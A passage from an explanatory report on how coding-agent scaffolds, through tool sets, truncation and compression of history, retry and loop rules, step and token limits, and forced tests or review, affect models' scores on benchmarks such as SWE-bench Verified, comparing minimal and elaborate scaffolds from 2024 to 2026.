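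The developers also removed much of the prompt, the hand-written retrieval code and the rules for managing context, so the test can't isolate the effect of the menu. Vercel also sells the sandbox where the new agent runs its commands. Still, the case is a plausible example of exclusion, because the old tools gave the model summaries, while the new shell gave it the original files. The developers sensibly add that the change worked only because those files were already clear and well organised.

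GitHub tested a shorter tool list on much larger benchmarks. It cut the default set in its Copilot assistant for the code editor VS Code from 40 built-in tools to 13. It reports higher success rates with both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. But GitHub introduced two other systems at the same time, one to select relevant tools and one to group them, and these may explain some of the improvement. GitHub was also concerned about clutter, since users can connect the assistant to hundreds of further tools and the model has to choose among them.

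Replacing old tools can also backfire, as GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes. The company's code-review agent had its own tools for listing directories, searching and reading code, partly inspired by SWE-agent and designed for earlier models that made fewer tool calls. When the developers switched to the command-line tools that other Copilot products used, the reviews got worse. They fixed the problem by changing the workflow around the new tools. If they had stopped at the first comparison, they would have concluded that the old tools suited the model better, but the instructions for the new tools were at least part of the problem.

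## Truncated observations and compressed history

Even with good tools, a model can use only the output that the scaffold passes on and keeps. Observation truncation cuts a long output before the model sees it. History compression drops, masks or summarises text that the model has already seen. Early scaffold builders had good reasons for both, since context windows were small and longer inputs often made models worse. Context windows are now much larger, so these cuts may be restricting models unnecessarily.

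### What each method throws away

| Method | What the model loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting a long output | Part of one output, before reading it | Usually the beginning, the end or both |
| Windowed file view | Nothing for good, since it can scroll | The current window, such as 100 lines |
| Masking old observations | The outputs of all but the last few actions | Its reasoning, its commands, recent outputs and short placeholders |
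| Clearing old reasoning | Its earlier thinking | Its commands and their outputs |
| Summarising | The exact content of all older turns | A summary and the most recent turns |
| Full reset | The whole conversation | A handoff note and any files on disk |

Masking means keeping only the last few observations, as SWE-agent does with a window of five. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) define it with a window of M turns, and set M to 10 in their main experiments. At turn t, the model sees the output of turn i in full if i ≥ t − M, and a placeholder otherwise.

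The scaffold summarizes older turns in batches. Once 31 turns have built up since the last summary, it sends the oldest 21 and the previous summary to a model, which writes a new summary. The latest ten turns stay unchanged.

Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn in their early tests, which is why masking alone saves so much. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, of which 840 are output, the full history has 100,000 tokens after 100 turns. The masked history has about 24,400, which is 160 from each turn plus ten full outputs, ignoring the placeholders. With summaries, the history never exceeds about 31,000 tokens plus the summary itself. The masked history keeps growing and passes 31,000 tokens after about 140 turns, so masking delays an overflow but can't prevent one in a very long run.

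Many developers call summarising "compaction". Anthropic distinguishes it from a full reset, because after compaction the same agent carries on with a shortened history.

Whichever method the scaffold uses, the model can't use a discarded detail unless it retrieves it again. Often it can, because the file is still on disk or rerunning the command gives the same output. Other details are harder to recover, such as the reason for rejecting an earlier repair or the output of a test that fails intermittently.

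*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which compaction must eventually fail. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin, and it must later report the result of one particular toss. A summary of limited length can't hold an unlimited number of results, so after enough tosses some will be missing. The problem disappears if the scaffold also saves every message to a log that the agent can search, because the agent can then look up any result without keeping its whole history in context.

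### A missing line in a test log

Here is an invented sequel to the `requests` bug. The model has repaired the conversion of `b'GET'` in `sessions.py` and now runs the whole test suite. The output has 400 lines, and the scaffold shows only the first and last 20. The important parts of the full log are these:

```
line   1   collected 188 items
line 207   E   assert 404 == 200
line 215   server log: unknown method "b'GET'" for /final
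line 399   FAILED tests/test_redirects.py::test_bytes_method - assert 404 == 200
line 400   1 failed, 187 passed
```

The model receives lines 1, 399 and 400. They show that a redirect test got a "404 Not Found", which usually means a wrong address, so the model may start changing the code that builds addresses. The omitted line 215 shows that the original bug also exists in the code that handles redirects.

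If the scaffold marks the gap with a note such as "360 lines omitted" and the model has a shell, truncation does little harm. The model can rerun only the failing test, which takes one extra call and will probably produce output short enough to fit. A model that doesn't try this, or has no steps left, may submit a wrong fix. If the scaffold cuts the log without a note, even a strong model may mistake the visible lines for the whole output.

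A stronger model should be better at working around this kind of cut, as long as it can see that the output was cut and can run the command again. Direct evidence is scarce, however. Fan and colleagues cut tool results to 24,000 characters in all 176 of their settings, so their experiment can't show how much that cut hurts performance. In the 2024 tests of SWE-agent's file viewer, GPT-4 Turbo did better with a 100-line window than with the whole file, but it could scroll the window to see the rest.

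There is better evidence on letting the model filter its own tool results. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, when every tool result went straight into its context, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first. A fixed rule for what to keep is set before anyone knows the question, whereas a model can filter for what the task requires, for example by searching a log for "unknown method".

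Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, found the same with office tasks that use tools such as email, calendars and databases. Each task came in several sizes. At the size where the relevant tool outputs totaled about 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the tasks with ordinary tool calls and 49.3% when it could also call the tools from code and read only the final result. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, rose from 10.7% to 24.0%.

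### What a shorter history can gain

Compression helps most by keeping a run from ending when the history outgrows the context window. Fan and colleagues measured this by giving the same models windows of four sizes. Without compression, an average of 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window, and 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token window. With any of their four compression methods, no run overflowed.

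A shorter history also costs less. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking and summaries each cut the cost per task by 41% to 57% in four of their five setups. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost of running three open models on rented hardware. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window.

The percentage saved in money is smaller than the percentage saved in tokens if the provider discounts repeated text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text at the start of a prompt that it has already processed. When a scaffold rewrites an early part of the history, everything after the change loses that discount. Writing the summaries also costs money, up to 7.2% of the total in Lindenbauer and colleagues' experiments.

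The third possible benefit is less distraction. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96.0% of tasks at the 8,000-token size and 14.7% at 256,000, with the same instructions. In one long run, a model read a machine's vibration value correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. In another, the model fetched the first 100 products in a shop's catalogue, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

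Those scores reflect more than distraction. A larger catalogue takes more work to search even if the model isn't distracted. Opus 4.5 also has a 200,000-token window, so at the largest size the scaffold had to drop the oldest text, and the model had to repeat calls to recover it. When Zeng and colleagues deleted old tool results at the 128,000-token size, scores on the 75 tasks rose by only 1.3 points for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (one task each) and 2.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash (two tasks).

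### Scores with and without compression

Fan and colleagues compared no compression with four methods: masking, masking with a tool for recalling the original outputs, summarising, and a combination of all three. The combined method masks old outputs once the history fills 60% of the usable window, and summarises older turns only if the history still exceeds 85%. Averaged over the four methods and four models, compression raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

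The average hides large differences between models. In this table, the compressed scores are the means of the four methods:

| Model | None, 32k window | Compressed, 32k | None, 128k window | Compressed, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 54.8% | 59.8% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 12.6% | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.7% |

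With the 128,000-token window, compression made almost no difference to the smallest Nemotron and added about 6 points to the largest, although the claim about rigid scaffolds would suggest that it helps the small model and hurts the large one. The 550B model works for longer, so more of its runs would overflow the window without compression. Fan and colleagues also looked at what the models did in each turn and found that compression mostly let the runs continue, without changing the order or mix of activities much.

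The models rarely used the recall tool, even where the scaffold had deleted the most. Averaged across settings, they called it 0.54 times per task with the smallest window and 0.007 times with the largest. The 30B Nemotron made nearly all the calls. In the setting where it used the tool most, over four times per task, it scored 3.4 points lower than with masking alone. Perhaps reading old output back in used up the space that masking had saved.

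Lindenbauer and colleagues got a mixed but mostly reassuring result with SWE-agent. These are resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

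Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that simple masking does about as well as summaries and usually costs less, partly because summaries tended to make runs longer. With Qwen3-Coder, runs with summaries had 15% more turns than those with the full history. They suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. In a test with 50 tasks, masking first and summarising late was cheaper than either method alone, but only after they adjusted the settings.

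Belcak and colleagues shortened the history the most. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in mini-SWE-agent and a closely related scaffold, on six benchmarks of long tasks. In one version, the model summarised its progress whenever the conversation reached a threshold, and the scaffold started a new conversation with the original task and that summary. The thresholds ranged from 6,000 to 36,000 tokens. Compared with the full history, Opus 4.5's scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, scores fell by more than 2 points in at most five of the 22 settings.

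An even stricter version limited each conversation to one action. The model received the task and its notes, took an action, read the result and updated the notes. The scaffold then discarded everything else.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best threshold | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
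| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The middle column overstates the benefit of compression because it shows the best of four settings. Random variation between runs probably explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.4-point gain on SWE-bench. With the full history, its runs there had a median peak of 18,000 tokens, and the best setting starts to summarise only at 36,000, so most of its runs would never have reached that point.

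The last column is a better test, because the rule applied to every action in every run. The stronger model lost a little on both benchmarks and the weaker one didn't, which fits the claim. But GPT-5.6 Sol lost ten tasks out of 500 and three out of 89, which is well within the variation between reruns. It is more surprising that such an extreme restriction hurt both models so little.

### Where compression lowered scores

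The clearest reversal in these experiments occurred with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting it think for up to 800 tokens before each action raised its full-history score from 32.8% to 40.4%. Masking lowered the thinking version's score by 4 points and summaries lowered it by 9, although both raised the non-thinking version's score. With summaries, the thinking version scored below the non-thinking one, so a tester who used only that scaffold would have concluded that thinking made Gemini worse at repairing code.

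Both of these losses are significant in Lindenbauer and colleagues' results, although they write that compression saved money without significantly reducing resolve rates. Their other models don't show the same pattern. Thinking made Qwen3-32B slightly more tolerant of compression, and Qwen3-Coder, the strongest model in the study, lost nothing. So greater ability by itself can't explain Gemini's vulnerability.

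Hu and colleagues report that their compression component harmed two strong models on ProgramBench, their benchmark of writing whole programs. The component saves very long outputs to files, leaving a path and a short preview in the prompt. If the history grows too long, it trims messages and shortens old observations, but keeps the last 20 messages and any outputs it rates as valuable. If that isn't enough, a model writes a summary.

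| Model | Score without | Score with compression | Change in steps | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42.88 | 38.02 | −41% | −54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.14 | 41.29 | −62% | −77% |

Hu and colleagues think the models lost requirements, interface details and the state of their own work, all of which they needed later. That is plausible for a program of thousands of lines, but it fits poorly with compression's limit of 350,000 tokens. Without compression, Qwen3.7-Max's input averaged about 38,000 tokens per step and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's about 71,000. A history that grows steadily ends at about twice its average length, which here is still far below the limit. Some runs must have been much longer than average, but a typical run probably never grew long enough to be trimmed.

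The remaining possible causes are the two parts of the component that can act before the limit. Previews apply to any very long output, whatever the size of the history, and compaction is available on request. Either might have led the models to stop too soon, for instance if a preview looked like a complete answer.

The shorter runs may themselves explain the lower scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 54 steps instead of 142 and wrote 63% fewer tokens, and an agent that writes so much less will probably produce a less complete program. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, compression made runs longer because they no longer overflowed.

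Hu and colleagues also tested a scaffold with all their components switched on, including compression. It scored 50.25 with Qwen3.7-Max and 51.35 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, higher than with any single component, and the runs were longer than in plain mini-SWE-agent. So the same compression didn't prevent high scores when the scaffold also had file tools, a to-do list and specialised helper agents. They didn't test the full scaffold without compression, so we don't know whether it would have scored higher.

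### Why the results differ

The kind of task may explain the difference. Repairing an issue usually means changing a few lines, and the issue text stays in the prompt throughout. Writing a program requires remembering dozens of small observations about how the original behaves, though the model can recover much of what it forgets by running the original again. Zeng and colleagues' office tasks also require a model to gather many details, yet summaries had only small effects there, adding 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash and subtracting 2.7 for GPT-5.2. None of these experiments tests the same compression on both repairs and whole programs, so they can't settle whether the kind of task is responsible.

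Summary quality also matters. Anthropic gave three models the same compaction setup on BrowseComp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of how much text it could use before compaction, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the difference to newer models being better at choosing what to remember. It gives no scores without compaction, so some of the improvement may come from better searching.

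The notes that models keep while playing Pokémon show a similar change. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. If a model writes its own summaries, this part of the scaffold improves whenever the model does. A masking rule can't improve this way, nor can summaries that the builder still assigns to an older, cheaper model.

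But that doesn't explain why these studies disagree. Fan and colleagues had each model summarise its own history in a separate call, while Belcak and colleagues had each model do so within the conversation. Both found that summarising did little harm.

An agent can manage with one action per conversation partly because its files stay on disk. Its edits are still in the codebase, and a command such as `git diff` lists all of them, so the notes need to hold only what the files don't show, such as which ideas have already failed. But Hu and colleagues' agents did worse even though they also kept their code and the full text of every long output on disk. Saved information helps only if the model goes back for it, and models often seem not to, judging by Fan and colleagues' recall tool.

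The case for capping is better for limits that developers chose when context windows were smaller. Suppose a developer set a 32,000-token limit years ago and never raised it. In Fan and colleagues' results, the 550B Nemotron averaged 54.8% with compression at that limit and 66.1% with compression at 128,000. Keeping the old limit would lower its score by about 11 points, compared with about 3 for each of the other three models. Within the Nemotron family, the largest model loses by far the most. With a 64,000-token limit, its loss shrinks to less than 2 points. Fan and colleagues ran each setting once and didn't test this comparison for significance, but 11 points is more than scores have varied when an unchanged setup was rerun.

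Belcak and colleagues used limits of 16,000 to 48,000 tokens on the same benchmark and saw no such loss. Their models probably needed less room. Opus 4.5's full histories on SWE-bench peaked at a median of 32,000 tokens, so about half of its runs would have fit in a window that size without compression. The 550B Nemotron resolved only 6.4% of tasks in a 32,000-token window without compression. The scaffolds may contribute to the difference, since Fan and colleagues' file tools don't let the model edit a file it hasn't yet read in the current session. A strong model that reads less can therefore have ample room within a limit that is too tight for another strong model.

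Even the right number of turns to keep depends on the rest of the scaffold. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved their ten-turn masking window from SWE-agent to OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on 50 tasks dropped sharply. It recovered when they widened the window to 58 turns. They suspect the score dropped because OpenHands keeps failed edits in the history, while SWE-agent removes them. A few failed edits could fill most of a ten-turn window and push out the code the model was trying to change.

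### Context resets that a later model didn't need

Anthropic's account of resets, mentioned earlier, is the best-known account of a compression rule going out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed the resets, but Opus 4.5 didn't. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early, which the engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a history that was still partly full. Resets worked, but they made the scaffold more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run.

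With Opus 4.5, the Anthropic engineer who built the three-agent coding scaffold dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session. This removed the harshest form of compression, but the scaffold still summarised the history automatically when it grew too long, so the change was much smaller than giving the model its full history back.

*Agent Harness Design* adds that removing such leftovers matters because they can "bottleneck Claude's performance". It reports no comparison of Opus 4.5 with and without resets, so this is a reasonable expectation rather than a measurement. A reset could hurt a model that doesn't need one, because the fresh agent has only the information in the handoff note. If the note leaves out a failed approach, the agent may try it again. But Belcak and colleagues effectively reset Opus 4.5 after every action, and its scores didn't fall, so an occasional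 reset with a good note probably wasted money and time more than it limited what Opus 4.5 could do.

Anthropic has since tried to avoid making such decisions permanent. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, its engineers write that it is hard to know which parts of a history later turns will need, and that discarding the wrong ones can make a run fail. Their hosted service therefore stores a complete log of each session outside the context window. The scaffold can compress what the model sees however its developers choose and still reread any part of the log. If a future model works better with more of its history, the developers can change how the scaffold compresses it, because the full log is still available.

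## Retry rules, step limits and forced checks

Retry rules, step limits and forced checks determine whether a model gets another turn and what it must do before the run can end. Builders added most of these rules because early agents got stuck in loops, stopped too soon or submitted patches they had never run. But the rules can also interrupt a model that is working sensibly.

| Rule | Failure it guards against | Sound work it can spoil |
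|---|---|---|
| Limited retries after malformed replies | Endless replies that the scaffold can't read | A good repair by a model that struggles with the layout |
| Loop detection | Repeating a failing action until the budget is gone | Waiting for a slow build, or rerunning an intermittent test |
| Automatic submission at a limit | Losing a finished repair because the model never submitted it | A change that the model was halfway through |
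| Ban on early submission | Stopping with most of the work undone | Finished work that the model then keeps altering |
| Cap on steps, time or money | Runaway cost | A long run that is still making progress |
| Cap on the length of one reply | Reasoning that never ends | Long reasoning before a difficult edit |
| Forced tests or review | Patches that nobody has checked | A correct patch that fails a faulty check |

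### Retries after malformed replies

SWE-agent's limit of three malformed replies in a row matters less for models that rarely produce malformed replies. Suppose a run lasts 50 turns and each reply has the same independent chance of being malformed. If that chance is 20%, about 27% of runs will reach the limit, compared with about one in 21,000 if it is 1%.

The main defence of retry rules is that leaving an old one in place should do a strong model little harm, because each retry uses one model call and a strong model rarely needs one. This holds only if the errors don't have a common cause. A strong model that has learned a different format may get the layout wrong every time, and then the third attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first unless the error message explains the problem.

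### Five identical calls, then eight

Loop detection needs a rule for which repeated actions are pointless. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts consecutive calls to the same tool with arguments that match byte for byte. After five identical calls, whether or not they fail, it reminds the model to do something else. After eight identical failing calls, it ends the run. Reading the next part of a file doesn't count as a repeat, because the position in the file is one of the arguments. Calls that the scaffold refused for lack of permission don't count as failures under this rule.

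The rule addresses a real problem. Rombaut cites a study of three agents whose failing runs contained repetitive cycles of actions that didn't adapt to the results. But a model can have good reasons to repeat a call. The most common case, rerunning a test after each edit, doesn't trigger the rule, because the edit is a different call and ends the streak.

Waiting for something is more of a problem. The scaffold kills any shell command after two minutes by default and ten minutes at most, so a build that takes 25 minutes has to run in the background. The model might check on it once a minute:

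```
sleep 60; test -f build/finished
```

The check returns an error code until the file exists, which the scaffold reports to the model as an error. After the fifth check, the model receives the reminder that "Repeating it will NOT work", which is false here. After the eighth check, the run ends with the build about a third done.

Tests that fail intermittently cause a milder conflict. To find out how often a test fails, the model has to run it repeatedly without changing anything. The reminder for calls that don't fail, "you already have this result", may then be wrong because the next result may be different. Repeating the test is still fairly safe, since a test that fails half the time has only a 1 in 256 chance of failing on any given eight runs in a row.

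A capable model can easily avoid the rule by waiting nine minutes between checks or putting the waiting loop inside a single command, and it has three more calls after the reminder to do so. A weak model can also avoid it by accident if it attempts the same hopeless edit with slightly different spacing each time. A looser definition of "identical" would catch more of those edits, but it would also catch more cases of sensible waiting. Fan and colleagues kept the rule on in all their settings, so we can't tell from their results whether it raised or lowered any model's score.

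### Who decides that the work is finished

Automatic submission is probably the least harmful of these rules, at least in a benchmark. On SWE-bench, an incomplete patch scores no worse than no patch, and some patches are complete when the run reaches its limit. Liu and Han score whatever is in the repository when a run reaches a step or time limit. In one set of 45 hard tasks, nine runs of Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode ran out of time, and three of them still passed. In everyday use, an incomplete change can be worse than no change, so the same rule needs more care.

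Agents that stop too early need the opposite rule. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Most models ended their runs early in BasicAgent, the simpler of two scaffolds, even though the best agent they tested earned only 21.0% of the available credit. The other, IterativeAgent, removes the tool for submitting and prompts the model to take one step at a time.

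The effect of banning a model from stopping early should depend on why it stops. A model that gives up after an hour on a task that needs days could gain a lot, but one that would have used its time well gains nothing, and may do worse if the prompt makes it work in smaller steps than it would have chosen. Because IterativeAgent both bans early stopping and prompts the model to work in smaller steps, a difference between the two scaffolds can't be credited to the ban alone.

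PaperBench also shows how a limit based on older models can remain in use when newer ones are tested. The benchmark doesn't restrict an agent's running time and only encourages researchers to report it, but *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) stops both agents after one hour because the original experiments had found little improvement beyond that point. The cap saves money, and it is less severe than it sounds because the study used a lighter version of the benchmark that grades only the code and doesn't require the agent to run the experiments. But the finding behind the cap came from the models in the original experiments. A later model that could still make progress in its fifth hour would be stopped before it got there, and its score would seem to confirm that an hour is enough.

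### Limits on steps, time and tokens

Any fair test needs a resource limit, because an agent that runs for a week isn't comparable with one that stops after ten minutes. Within that limit, the model can still decide how to use its resources, and the tester can raise the limit to see whether the score changes. But rules about what counts as a loop, or when the model must test its work, replace the model's judgement, and raising the limit doesn't remove them.

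Generous step limits seem to matter little. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps in each of their three scaffolds. Across the 3,402 task attempts in the first runs of their main experiment, only three failed attempts ended at that limit. By contrast, the ten-step limit in the Django experiment lowered the larger model's score by about 24 points.

An attempt that hits a limit might have failed without it. On the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode had 5,760 seconds per task, while Claude Code had 36,000. Over two runs, 12 of OpenCode's attempts ran out of time. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the longer limit, none did. OpenCode still passed only 32 of 89 scored attempts, up from 31 of 89, because the model mostly couldn't solve the tasks that used the extra time.

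Time limits also depend on the speed of the hardware and software that serve the model. With the locally served Qwen models, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long, so Liu and Han allowed it more time. An equal time limit for every scaffold would have given Claude Code about half as many steps.

An equal token budget isn't neutral between scaffolds either. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger task set, at about 83%. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores as if every run that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens had failed. The scores fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. No run had this budget, and a model that knew about it might have written less. Still, the calculation shows that a tight budget mostly favors the scaffold in which the model writes least.

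### Replies cut off in the middle of a thought

The clearest measured loss from these rules involves the cap on the length of a single reply. Fan and colleagues allow 16,384 tokens, and OpenCode allowed about 32,000 in Liu and Han's experiment. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the 445 scored tasks of the larger set. In 34 of OpenCode's runs, the model was still reasoning when its last reply reached the cap. All but one of those runs failed, and 32 ended without any change to the repository, after a median of 11 steps.

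Claude Code also cut off replies, in 52 runs, but it almost always prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the cap. Runs with a cut-off reply passed 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the rest. Most of the damage seems to come from treating an unfinished reply as the end of the work, rather than from the token cap itself.

Limits and technical faults seem to explain about half of OpenCode's deficit. If we leave out the tasks on which either scaffold hit a limit or lost a run to a technical fault, the deficit shrinks from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. This estimate assumes that OpenCode would otherwise have done about as well as its rivals on the omitted tasks.

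Direct attempts to fix the problem gave weaker results. On 73 affected tasks, Liu and Han raised the cap to 131,000 tokens and ran each version twice. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which chance could explain (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make a model continue. On 41 tasks that had failed, the average pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it. But the model usually didn't reach the cap the second time, so the prompt appeared in only 15% of the new runs and the experiment was unlikely to detect a benefit.

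None of the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's OpenCode runs ended at this cap, so the cap hurt the stronger model in this pair more, which fits the claim that rigid scaffolds hold back stronger models. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher than both, and with the same cap it did as well in OpenCode as in Claude Code. The cap puts models that write very long replies at risk, whether or not they are the strongest.

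### Tests that the prompt asks for

Many scaffolds tell the model to test its patch, and some require it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when testing is optional, using runs on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt only recommends testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

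Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompt for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. Depending on the model, the prompt change affected whether it wrote any test files on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. The number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, or 2.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For three of the four models, the number of calls or tokens changed substantially. An instruction to write tests therefore seems to affect how many calls or tokens a run uses much more than whether it resolves the task.

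One reason may be that models use test files mainly to see what the code does. Chen and colleagues found that these files contain more statements that print values than statements that check a condition. A model without a test file can print the same values with a short command. Their count of test files also leaves out scripts with names such as `reproduce.py`, so a run without a "test file" may still have included plenty of testing.

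The experiment changed advice, which the models often ignored, so it doesn't show what happens when the scaffold runs tests itself and sends the failures back for repair. Rombaut suggests that such enforced testing may matter more than a model's own habit of writing tests. That could be right, since enforcement guarantees that the model sees the failures, but it would still have to be tested by switching the enforcement on and off.

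### Checks that can block a patch

A forced check does the most harm when it can reject correct work. The project developers' own fixes failed more than half of the reproduction tests that GPT-4o wrote in Agentless, so a rule blocking every patch that failed its test would usually have blocked the correct one. Agentless avoided this by using the tests only to choose among patches.

Syntax checks can also be less strict. SWE-agent undoes an edit that introduces a syntax error, but Fan and colleagues' scaffold only warns about it, so the model can make a change in two steps even if the first step breaks the code.

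Forced review, in which a second model call must approve the patch, has the same weakness. As an invented example, suppose the reviewer flags 60% of wrong patches and 10% of correct ones. The model then repairs 30% of the flagged wrong patches but breaks half of the flagged correct ones.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong patches repaired | +10.8 | +1.8 |
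| Correct patches spoiled | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Correct after review | 48.8% | 87.3% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both columns, but the strong model writes more correct patches, so the reviewer has fewer real errors to catch and more chances to object wrongly. The loss would disappear if the strong model ignored bad objections, or if a better reviewer made fewer of them. It is most likely to persist when a builder upgrades the model that writes the patches but keeps an older, cheaper one to approve them.

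## Minimal and elaborate scaffolds on SWE-bench from 2024 to 2026

Leaderboards cover several generations of models, so they can show whether elaborate scaffolds have kept their advantage over a very simple one. A leaderboard score can't isolate the effect of any single restriction or convenience, because real scaffolds combine many of them. The simple scaffold in most of these comparisons is mini-SWE-agent, which the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-agent released in July 2025.

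### One shell and about 100 lines

The main loop of mini-SWE-agent is short enough to read in a few minutes. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, goes through the first version, which in simplified form works like this:

```
history = [instructions, task]
while not finished:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    history.append(reply)
    output = run_in_new_process(command_from(reply))
    history.append(output)
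```

The often-quoted 100 lines are the agent class, which contains this loop. The environment, the model connection and the script that starts a run add a bit more code, according to *Nano SWE Agent*, the project's entry in PyPI, Python's public package index. The agent's only tool is bash, a widely used shell.

Each command runs in a new process instead of one continuous shell session. File edits persist, but if the model runs `cd src`, the next command still starts in the original folder, so the model has to write `cd src && pytest` instead. This is slightly awkward, but the developers consider separate processes important for stability. Separate processes also let a tester move the agent into an isolated container by changing a single call.

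The scaffold appends each reply and each output to the history and never edits earlier entries, so the saved record of a run is exactly what the model received. It omits almost everything the same team had built into SWE-agent to help GPT-4 Turbo, including the file viewer, syntax check, search tool and masking of old observations.

The SWE-agent team explains on PyPI that it focused heavily on tools and special interfaces in 2024, but that a year later more capable models no longer needed much of this. The team wanted to know whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work "nearly as well". That agent, mini-SWE-agent, resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, according to the SWE-bench website's news list. The same list gives 12.47% for SWE-agent in March 2024, but with an older model on the original benchmark, so most of the difference comes from better models and different tasks.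 The team now recommends mini-SWE-agent as the default and SWE-agent for people who want to experiment with tools or history handling.

The small scaffold also served to compare models. The main leaderboard makes this hard because it mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench team therefore added a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent with the same configuration. SWE-bench's rules forbid tuning that configuration for higher scores.

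### The shrinking lead of richer scaffolds

Hu and colleagues compared pairs of entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used the same model. They report the richer scaffolds' leads over mini-SWE-agent, and the first three rows below show scores calculated from those leads. The last two rows come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, an online collection of published results, dated February 2026. "Tools" is the leaderboard's label for another scaffold.

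| Model and release | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 67.6% | – | – | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 68.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.0% | – |

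The lead of richer scaffolds over minimal ones shrank with newer Claude models. It was 10 to 14 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 to 7 with Sonnet 4, and about 1 point or less with Opus 4.5.

A lead tends to shrink as fewer unsolved tasks remain, but that explains only part of the trend. OpenHands's lead also shrank as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, from 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% with Sonnet 4 and 5% with Opus 4.5.

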